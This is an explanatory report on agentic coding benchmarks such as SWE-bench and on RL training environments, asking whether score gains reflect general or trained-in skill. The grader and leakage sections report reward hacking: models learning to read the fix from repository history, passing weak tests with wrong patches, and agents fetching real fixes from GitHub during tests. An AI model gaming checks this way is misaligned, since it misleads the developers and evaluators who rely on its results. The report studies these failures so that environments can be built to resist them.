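# Agentic Coding Benchmarks and RL Environments: General Capability or Trained-In Skill?

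## Agents, harnesses, benchmarks and training environments

A coding agent is a language model that does programming work on its own, repeatedly reading files, running commands, editing code and checking the results until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Developers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded programming tasks. The best known is SWE-bench. When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-bench* (2023), the strongest model they tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset. It passed 422 of 447 tasks, and 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest, which they ran separately.

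Models improved in those three years, but developers also began to train them on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's, using reinforcement learning (RL), a method that strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. So a high score may now mean that the model has become a better programmer, that it has become better at one sort of exercise, or that the measurement is inaccurate. The way people build agents, benchmarks and training tasks helps explain why these possibilities are hard to tell apart.

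### The agent loop and the harness

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a program called a harness (many authors write "scaffold"), which supplies tools and instructions and calls the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the request and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool request.

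One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with every round. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a much shorter substitute, a step called compaction.

Harnesses vary a good deal. Of the three that Liu and Han compared, mini-SWE-agent has only one tool, the command line, and no compaction, so an attempt stops when its history outgrows the context window. Claude Code and OpenCode add special tools for searching and editing files, long instructions and automatic compaction. Small choices can also matter. While building a harness for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's engineers noticed that models sometimes got relative file paths wrong after moving to another folder, so they changed the tool to require full paths.

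Everything else comes from the model, including which file to open, how to interpret an error message, what change to write, and when to stop. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, a point that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes about evaluating any agent. The harness's share of the score has changed over time. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on one version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. With the 2026 models that Liu and Han ran, most of the gaps they could establish were under 5 points, though a few pairings of model and harness differed by much more.

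### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench tasks come from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Users file issues (bug reports or feature requests), and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 professional developers screen 1,699 of these for unclear issues and unfair tests, and kept 500.

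One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that the function `kernS`, which converts text into a formula, crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report includes a few lines of code that trigger the crash and the error message, which shows that the program used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and a copy of SymPy at the base commit, the version saved just before a human fixed the bug. It does not receive the human's fix (the "gold patch") or the tests that came with it.

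Successful attempts at this kind of task tend to follow a pattern. In an example Anthropic published, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked over the repository's layout, wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, ran it and saw the failure, edited the source code, ran the script again, and submitted after 12 steps. Other attempts took more than 100. For `kernS`, the script is nearly a copy of the user's report, and the hard part is finding the path through the function that never assigns the variable.

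To grade the agent's work, a program applies its changes to the code and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and must now pass. For `kernS`, they check that the function returns the formula 2x/(x−1) when given the text from the report. Tests in the second group passed before and must still pass, which catches fixes that break something else. The median task in the original benchmark has 51 of these. The agent gets no credit for a task if any test fails, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

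The codebases average 438,000 lines and the human-written fixes about 33, so much of the difficulty is in finding the code to change. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that around 90% of the Verified tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro also consist of issues to resolve in real repositories.

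### The same parts serve for training

A SWE-bench task is stored as a short record. The SWE-bench documentation lists its fields, the most important of which are the repository, the base commit, the issue text, the human fix and the two groups of tests. Together with a sandbox and tools, the record provides four working parts: a starting state, a prompt, a set of tools and a grader.

Reinforcement learning needs the same four things. Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI labs and at the startups that supply them. Their first example of an RL environment is a code repository at a specific commit with failing tests, which they compare to SWE-bench Verified. In training, the model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) towards what worked. The same task can be used for testing, where the score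 is recorded and the weights stay fixed. A developer can also save the successful attempts and train a model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

Companies that supply RL environments say they can be used for both training and evaluation. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of them, calls RL environments and agent evaluations "basically the same thing (dataset + harness + scoring rules)". NVIDIA's documentation lists model evaluation alongside training as a use of an environment. But an employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

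The overlap dates back to SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues used nearly the same procedure as for the benchmark to collect another 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes, and trained their own models on them. They took these pairs from 37 other projects to keep answers to the test tasks out of the training data. This addresses memorised answers, but it doesn't make the training tasks less similar to the test tasks, and most of the present dispute is about that similarity.

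### General capability and trained-in skill

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of bug fixes from Python projects, none of them in SWE-bench, and the model's SWE-bench score goes up by 20 points.

The gain may be general capability, meaning ability that carries over to tasks, tools and formats unlike those in training. The model should then also do better at designing new features, finishing half-written functions, writing in programming languages left out of training, and working inside a harness it has never run in. Or the gain may be trained-in skill, meaning ability confined to tasks, tools and formats like the trained ones. The improvement should then shrink as the work gets less like the training tasks, and eventually disappear or even turn into a loss. Both cases would show the same 20-point gain on SWE-bench, so more testing on SWE-bench cannot tell them apart.

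Researchers use "transfer" to mean that training on some tasks causes better performance on tasks the training did not include. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) define general coding capability as the hidden factor that explains why models that do well on one programming task tend to do well on others. That definition is reasonable, but correlated scores are weak evidence of such a factor once developers train on all the tasks being tested. If a company trains a model on bug fixing, spreadsheets and command-line work, the model will score well on all three, and the scores will correlate across models even if no skill has carried over from one task to another.

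General capability and trained-in skill are matters of degree. Work can differ from the training tasks in programming language, project, length, harness, grading method or the kind of reasoning it requires, and a skill may transfer across some of these differences but not others. Trained-in skill is still real skill, and a model that reliably fixes small Python bugs is useful whatever else it can do.

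### How a score can rise

Shibaev and colleagues list several things that a high score on SWE-bench Verified may reflect. With faulty grading added, there are five.

1. The model has become better at programming in general, and the gain shows up in other work too.

2. The model has become better at this family of tasks, which for SWE-bench means small, well-described repairs in Python projects. The gain holds on new tasks of the same sort and fades outside them.

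3. The model fits the format or the harness better. Brand and Denain found that some models were often unable to call the tools in the harness they used, and failed tasks for that reason alone. Training that cured only this would lift the score without making the model any better at finding bugs.

4. The answers have leaked. The human fixes are public, and developers train models on public code; OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub, and the two discarded those runs and cut off the network.

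5. The grading is at fault. Tests that miss a bug give credit for a wrong fix, and a model can learn to exploit that. Tests can also be too strict: one task in the original SWE-bench required a warning in exact words that the issue never mentioned, so a model could pass only by knowing or guessing them. Repairing the benchmark moves scores too. GPT-4o went from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the Verified set, and the model had not changed. OpenAI allows that some of the jump may come from an easier mix of tasks, though scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

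Scores also vary by chance. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, so an announced gain of 2 or 3 points may not reflect a real improvement.

Any real improvement is probably a mixture of these, and the score gives no hint of the proportions.

### What depends on the answer

A forecast that AI will soon do most software engineering, based on the rise in scores from 2% in 2023 to more than 90% in 2026, assumes that the gains were mostly general. If they were mostly trained-in skill, the rise shows how fast developers can turn one kind of work into training tasks. That rate is also worth forecasting, but it depends on other things, such as the supply of good tasks and whether a grader can recognise good work.

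Most professional programmers work on private code that no model has seen, and buyers want to know how well an agent will do there. Shibaev and colleagues think a large gap between two models on a benchmark is usually a fair guide. Small gaps are not, and buyers mostly have to choose between models with similar scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a ranking by model name also leaves out the cost of each solved task, the time it takes and the amount of supervision. It cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as much input text.

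AI developers also use these scores to make safety decisions. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench as one of several tests to help judge how autonomously a model can act under its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. Training on similar tasks could make a model look more autonomous than it is in unfamiliar work, while broken tests or a poor harness could hide a real ability, which was OpenAI's concern about the original SWE-bench. The right way to check for dangerous abilities also depends on whether gains are mostly general or trained in. If they are general, a dangerous ability may appear in a model that nobody trained for it, so evaluators have to test widely. If they are mostly trained in, evaluators could learn a good deal from the list of environments the model was trained on, which developers rarely publish.

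## How a coding environment is built and used in reinforcement learning

To turn a code repository into a training environment, a builder has to pick a version of the code, package it so that it runs, find or invent a task, and write a grader. Each of these steps narrows what the model practises, so each can lead it to learn something that is useful only in that environment.

### Repository and container

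Most builders start from open-source projects and keep only the few they can run and test. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for training coding agents on long tasks, screened more than 1,000 GitHub repositories and kept 77. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained its agents on tasks from only 10 repositories, after excluding every project that appears in SWE-bench.

The builder pins the repository to one commit and puts it in a container, a sealed package of the code and the system files, language version and libraries it needs. Doing this by hand is slow, so builders now give much of the work to agents. *MindForge* (Chen, Chawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from pull requests. One agent reads the project's files and picks a language version. Another installs the libraries, writes a recipe that rebuilds the container from scratch, and writes a verifier, a script that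 checks whether the bug is fixed.

The pipeline produced working containers for just under half of about 3,900 pull requests, and yielded about 1,700 usable tasks. After a preliminary look, Chen and colleagues attributed the failures to pull requests that add features. A script can often verify a bug fix by calling the code that was broken and checking that it no longer crashes, but a new feature needs a test of what the feature should do. The surviving tasks therefore lean towards bug fixes, and a model trained on them gets less practice at design because design is harder to check.

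Storage limits also favor drawing many tasks from few repositories. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-Gym, an early training set, needs about 6 terabytes for its 2,400 tasks because each has its own container. SWE-smith, a later training set, uses shared containers and fits 50,000 tasks into 295 gigabytes. These tasks come from 128 repositories, about 390 from each, which is enough for a model to learn a project's layout and conventions. The model also begins every attempt in a working installation, so it gets little practice at setting one up.

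### Where the tasks come from

The most direct source of tasks is the record of programmers' past work. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents 2,438 tasks collected from real Python projects, in much the same form as SWE-bench's. R2E-Gym needs less of a record because its tasks start from commits, with generated tests and descriptions. Tasks of this kind are as untidy as real work, but their supply is limited to what somebody recorded. An agent trained on them also gets used to written reports that name a symptom, which many requests at work don't do.

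Another approach breaks working code on purpose. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a language model alters part of a project, and if the project's existing tests now fail, the altered code becomes a task. *SWE-smith* compares this method with SWE-bench's on Flask, a small Python web framework. Collecting each task the SWE-bench way took about 207 minutes, while the new method took 11 seconds and cost less than a cent per task. Barber and Denain heard quotes of $200 to $2,000 for a commissioned task.

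Artificial bugs have their own regularities. They appear only where tests can catch them. The SWE-TRACE team inserted bugs only into functions that the tests reach, and still generated about 140,000 candidates. Because the code worked before the bug was inserted, the repair may only require restoring a few lines, which a model could partly remember from the public project. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tried to get closer to human mistakes by reversing real fixes and training a model on the results to write bugs. SWE-smith's developers advise against using their tasks for evaluation. The pipeline writes no hidden tests, and they had not established how closely its bugs match real ones.

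*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks without needing a record of past code changes. An agent finds a working feature in a codebase, such as a command or a library function, removes its core code and writes a description of what the feature should do. The model being trained has to write the missing part. To make the tests, an agent runs the original code, which serves as the reference solution, on chosen inputs and records the outputs. This produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The median reference solution is 142 lines long, while human fixes in SWE-bench average about 33. The tasks are broader than bug fixing, but the model always fills in part of a finished design, in which someone else has already decided how the rest of the program will call the missing code.

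A later, separate pipeline, also named *MindForge*, removes all of the code. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) give the agent a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and the agent has to rewrite the program from scratch. They used these environments for supervised fine-tuning and collected 1,001 attempts by a stronger model at 562 programs. They kept an attempt if the agent finished properly and the result compiled, but did not filter by test results because they saw no clear threshold for success.

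### Writing and checking the grader

A grader has to fail broken code and pass correct code, and builders check both. The pull-request version of MindForge rebuilds the container from scratch and runs the verifier before and after the human fix. A language model then reads the verifier to check whether it runs the code. Ye and colleagues test each CodeMidas task in six fresh containers. The two with the unfinished code must fail, and the four with the reference solution must pass. Repeating the runs catches tests that pass or fail at random.

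These checks also prove that the task has a solution. But if every training task is solvable, the model never earns a reward for reporting that a request makes no sense or for asking what the user meant.

Before-and-after checks also try only two versions of the code, but an agent may submit any number of others. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which describes cloud data company Snowflake's system for training coding agents, took 21,099 tasks from three public training sets and kept the 17,861 that passed the before-and-after check. For each one, an agent used the issue text to write plausible but wrong fixes and ran the real grader on them. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong fix earned full reward. A language model judged which fixes were wrong, so some verdicts may be mistaken. The agent may also have missed wrong fixes that other tasks would accept.

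One issue asked the Amaranth project to rename `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, as Python had done. A one-line patch that made the new name an alias for the old one, instead of renaming anything, passed all 20 tests. Another issue concerned the inversion of black-and-white images in Pillow, an imaging library. The one decisive test called the function but ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. Overly strict tests were also common. On 3,143 tasks, the tests required some detail of the human fix that the issue never mentioned. In training, weak tests reward shallow repairs and overly strict ones reward guessing how the original programmer wrote the code, and neither habit is much use elsewhere.

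A model can also earn the reward without attempting a fix, which is known as reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality in an environment, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Code repositories store their own history, and training containers often include commits made after the bug, including the fix. In one Arctic-SWE run that left this history in place, the share of attempts that looked into it rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The model found the trick only occasionally at first, but training reinforced it because it earned the reward. This is a clear example of trained-in skill, since the reward went up but the trick is useless in any repository that does not already contain the fix.

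Builders now delete the later commits and cut off network access. Ye and colleagues also send an agent to hunt for leftover traces of the solution, and reject the task if the agent finds a usable one. Another agent reviews four attempts at each task and compares its judgement with the test results. These steps seem to help, since training on the 5,545 filtered tasks beat training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones by 4.6 points on DeepSWE, an issue-repair benchmark, though by only 0.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The unfiltered set also skipped the cleaning and the six-container check, so the comparison can't show which step mattered most.

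### From attempts to an update

Reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task. The attempts differ because a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. In the runs that Yuan and colleagues describe, each update used 16 tasks with 8 attempts at each, so 128 sandboxes were open at once.

The training algorithm then has to decide which attempts to make more likely. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, introduced a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each attempt with the others at the same task and assigns it an advantage:

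advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update raises the probability of every token the model wrote in that attempt if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The size of the advantage determines the strength of the update.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a bug fix, and two pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do. Other results work out as follows.

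| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no update | – |

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. The numerator and the standard deviation are then both zero, which leaves the formula undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes for the all-correct case. Trainers usually discard such groups. Over the first 127 updates of an Arctic-SWE run, 35.0% of attempts belonged to groups in which all eight failed and 16.6% to groups in which all eight passed, so more than half of the attempts used computing without contributing to training.

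Many researchers now question the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and says the formula gives such tasks the most weight. That is true of the single attempt whose result differs from the rest, which gets 2.65 in the table, but not of the group as a whole. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, for large groups, the total push is proportional to √(p(1−p)) with the division and to p(1−p) without it, where p is the pass rate. Both are greatest at p = 0.5. By these formulas, a task with one success in eight gets about 66% of the push of an evenly split one with the division, and 44% without it. CodeMidas and Arctic-SWE both leave the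 division out. When Liu and colleagues put it back, scores fell by 1.7 points on average, which is within the spread they saw between runs of one recipe, but training also became unstable late in the run.

### Setting the difficulty

Groups of attempts that all get the same result are useless for training, so builders aim for tasks that the current model sometimes solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These rules are close but not equivalent. At a true pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. With 128 attempts it is about 92%. With only eight it is about 15%, so most times the task came up, the computing would be wasted.

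*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of difficulty labels in RL with eight attempts per prompt, reports measurements that fit this arithmetic. Hard prompts produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, and easy ones on 5.26. When a hard prompt did contribute, the standard-deviation term scaled its update up by more than it did for an easy one, so hard prompts had less effect mainly because they contributed so rarely. One remedy is to make more attempts per prompt. CodeMidas uses 32 per task, and the original GRPO work used 64, on short mathematics problems that take far less compute to attempt.

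A pass rate of zero is also a problem because nobody can tell whether the task is very hard or broken unless a person solves it independently. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The model can still learn from the task at that rate, since eight attempts all have the same result only about 6% of the time, but it may learn more from the same computing on a harder task. Interviewees also wanted tasks that share skills and vary in difficulty, with pass rates of 0% for some, 5% for others and 30% for others, so that tasks the model can't solve now become learnable as it improves.

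A task's pass rate depends on the model and harness used to measure it, so calibration fits the training set to that model and harness. Ye and colleagues kept only tasks that a frontier model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. This removes many broken tasks, as they intended, but it also removes sound tasks that are much too hard for that model, and those might have been the best place to look for a new ability.

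### What long tasks add

Arctic-SWE allows an attempt up to 100 turns, and CodeMidas allows up to 500. The reward is sparse because the grader returns only a single number at the end. GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote, so if an agent spends 60 turns in the wrong file before finding the bug, the update reinforces those turns too. Useful steps occur more often in successful attempts than useless ones do, so training favors them over many attempts, but longer tasks require more attempts.

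Partial credit is the obvious solution. DeepSeekMath tries a version for mathematics in which a separate model scores every reasoning step, and each token's advantage depends on the scores that come after it. SWE-TRACE applies a similar idea to coding agents, using a model to score the agent's process against a list of criteria. A simpler scheme would set the reward to the fraction of tests passed. But on a median SWE-bench task, 51 tests already pass before the fix, so if only one other test checks the fix, an agent that does nothing would receive 51/52 of the reward.

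GRPO can also reinforce partial solutions as strongly as full ones when no attempt in the group does better, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose none of eight attempts solves the task, but two get half credit and the rest get zero. The mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the two half-solutions each receive an advantage of +1.73, the same as if both had been full solutions. Without the division, they would receive half the advantage of full solutions. Rewarding partial solutions this way can help a model make steady progress on tasks it could never finish at first, but it can also lead the model to keep completing only the easy half.

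Liu and colleagues score valid attempts as pass or fail. In their later runs, they also give a reward of −1 to invalid attempts, such as those with a malformed tool call, so that ending an attempt this way is worse than trying and failing. They also tested a penalty for long attempts, which raised the benchmark score to 60.0% at first, but a hundred updates later the score had fallen to 20.3%.

Long tasks run into the context window too. Arctic-SWE ends an attempt at 131,072 tokens, and an agent that has not fixed the bug by then gets zero. A model trained this way learns to work within that limit, but it gets no practice at resuming work from a compacted history, which long jobs in Codex or Claude Code require. Slow attempts may also be discarded. Many trainers keep updating the model while attempts are still running, and Arctic-SWE drops a whole group if its attempts began too many updates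 ago. Unless the developer spreads the load well, the longest tasks are likely to be dropped first.

### Arctic-SWE: recipe and data varied separately

When a model improves after training in a new environment, the improvement may come from the environment or from the training procedure. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters. Their paper is largely a company's account of its own system, most of its comparisons rest on a single run, and all of the training used one harness.

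They first tested the training procedure alone. A working method should be able to overfit, meaning that it brings the model to near-perfect scores on a small fixed set of tasks. They chose 160 tasks from R2E-Gym that the model had solved at least once in four tries, and trained on them repeatedly. Two public recipes reached about 70% but could not stay there. One had collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks, and the other fell to 36% and then recovered. A simple calculation shows why this matters for larger runs. If a model learns to solve tasks at rate g and loses the ability to solve them at rate d, the share it can solve settles at g/(g+d). A recipe that forgets at a quarter of the speed it learns will therefore stall at 80%, however much data it has.

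The harness caused part of the trouble. Many harnesses repair a malformed tool call or send the model a hint. If the attempt then succeeds, GRPO reinforces the malformed call along with the rest of the attempt. Liu and colleagues passed 13 deliberately malformed turns through the training code of four public RL frameworks, and most of the turns still ran. One turn gave the same parameter twice, and the parser kept the last value, so a command that deletes a folder ran instead of one that lists files.

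Their remedy, gating, ends the attempt with no reward at the first invalid turn. With it, the model reached 74.5% on the 160 tasks before it too collapsed. A stricter check on the raw text, before any repair, kept the score near 80%. Fixes to the surrounding system, such as making the training and generating software compute the same probabilities, raised it to about 96%. Gating also teaches habits specific to the harness. The model has to submit with one exact command, make only one tool call per turn, and write nothing between its reasoning and the call. Liu and colleagues describe the last two as preferences of their harness. Training in several harnesses would make such habits less rigid.

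Training on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with the original issues and tests raised the model's score from 47.4% to 62.0% on a 483-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. A rival project, FrogNano, reported 61.5% with the same base model, but it used a more elaborate method that generates new tasks during training, and about six times as many attempts. A well-tuned procedure on old data can therefore match a new kind of environment, and a developer who compares a new environment with a badly tuned baseline may overestimate the environment's benefit.

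Liu and colleagues held the training procedure fixed and changed only the tasks. At all five checkpoints, a model trained on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit scored higher than one trained on 7,500 that had mostly failed it, by 1.3 to 7.5 points according to Snowflake's summary. That probably overstates the benefit of an audit, because about 42% of the tasks in an unaudited set would be good. In a cleaner comparison, they trained two copies of the model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original loose tests and one with tests that an agent had tightened. On new tasks, the copy with tighter tests scored 59.1% after 200 steps, while the other never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps. By step 250, however, the copy with tighter tests had fully mastered only 29.0% of its training tasks, against 40.9% for the other.

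Combining the tuned recipe with the audited data gave 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 3 points above the recipe on its own. On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, the two runs tied at 38.3%, and on the second version the run with audited data scored slightly lower, at 59.7% against 60.5%. Liu and colleagues used the Verified tasks to choose which checkpoint and sampling settings to report, so Pro is the fairer test. The two runs differed in more than their data, so the paired comparisons are better evidence that clean tasks help. Nearly all of the gain over the untrained model came from applying the recipe to ordinary tasks.

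During the long training run on audited data, to save computing, the trainer permanently retired each task once the model had solved it eight times out of eight. The 4B model's Verified score peaked at step 250 and fell 8.6 points over the next 200 steps, while its training reward barely moved. When Liu and colleagues retested the model on a sample of the retired tasks, its average reward had fallen from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. The training reward didn't reflect this drop because it counted every retired task as solved. A 9B model trained the same way forgot almost nothing.

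## The view that scores reflect one general capability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, even when the tasks have little in common. This is the main evidence that rising scores reflect general capability. If developers raised each score separately, by training on that kind of task alone, a model's mathematics results should be a poor guide to its coding results, but they are a good one. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. From a model's scores on five of them, they could predict its other published scores with a median error of about 4 points. The five cover science questions, general knowledge, a very hard exam, programming contests and abstract puzzles, and none involves repairing a real codebase.

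A single underlying ability would explain this. Fixing a bug, proving a theorem and answering a chemistry question all require a model to follow instructions, combine several facts and detect its own mistakes. A model that gets better at those things should improve on all kinds of tasks, whichever ones its developer trained it on.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has built a single measure on this idea, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average would not work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them, so a model tested only on easy benchmarks would look better than it is. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology*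 gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

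Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best match the observed scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks on one scale. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and the capability estimate for a model tested only on the second takes that into account. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

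The formula assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

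Ho and colleagues also compared the index with time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for the hardest tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the single benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average time horizon. The broad index predicted better than this coding benchmark even though METR's tasks are mostly programming, but the comparison rests on few models.

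Developers can train towards the index's benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that the index then overestimates some models. An essay titled *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also objects to using such a scale to measure the size of a capability gap. A model that beats another on a decent test is probably better, but treating a rise from 110 to 120 as equal to a rise from 140 to 150, as Epoch does in theory, requires a much closer link between the test and the ability.

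### How closely scores move together

A simpler check is to compare rankings without using the formula. Epoch AI took 15 benchmarks and calculated a rank correlation for each pair, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. When Epoch grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One sentence on Epoch's page swaps these two figures, but the page's summary and the newsletter post *Benchmark scores are well correlated* both give them in this order.) So a mathematics benchmark predicts the ranking on a coding benchmark nearly as well as another coding benchmark does.

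Much of this correlation could come from comparing old models with new ones. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen because both grow with age, not because they reflect a general ability. Epoch makes the same point about its own data. METR's measurements run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the newer model would outscore the older one on almost any test.

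One way to deal with this is to remove the effect of release date, as Krakauer (2026) did in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* for 19 models. All 19 had scores on the same five benchmarks, which covered knowledge, science, mathematics and short programming problems. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line of score against release date and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The mean correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Every pair still correlated positively, so models that were good for their time on one benchmark were usually good for their time on the others. Nineteen models is a small sample, and a straight line may not remove the whole trend.

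Models released in the same month also differ greatly in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a public leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor behind their scores seemed to be a proxy for the number of parameters. When Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size affects several abilities and those abilities affect the scores, it fitted the data better and the dominant factor disappeared.

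This is compatible with the general view. If making a model larger improves it at nearly everything, that improvement is general. But it comes from scale, and it doesn't show whether training a model of fixed size on thousands of bug fixes would make it better at anything else.

### What principal component analysis adds

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, and if the first accounts for most of it, one number per model captures most of the variation in the table.

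Suppose two benchmarks are rescaled to have variance 1 and have a positive correlation r. The first principal component is their sum, which holds (1 + r)/2 of the variance, and the second is their difference, which holds (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.73, these shares are 86.5% and 13.5%. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component holds (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance, or about 75% for 15 benchmarks at 0.73. When every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, the weights in the first component are also all positive. A large first component with positive weights therefore mostly follows from the correlations and should not count as separate evidence.

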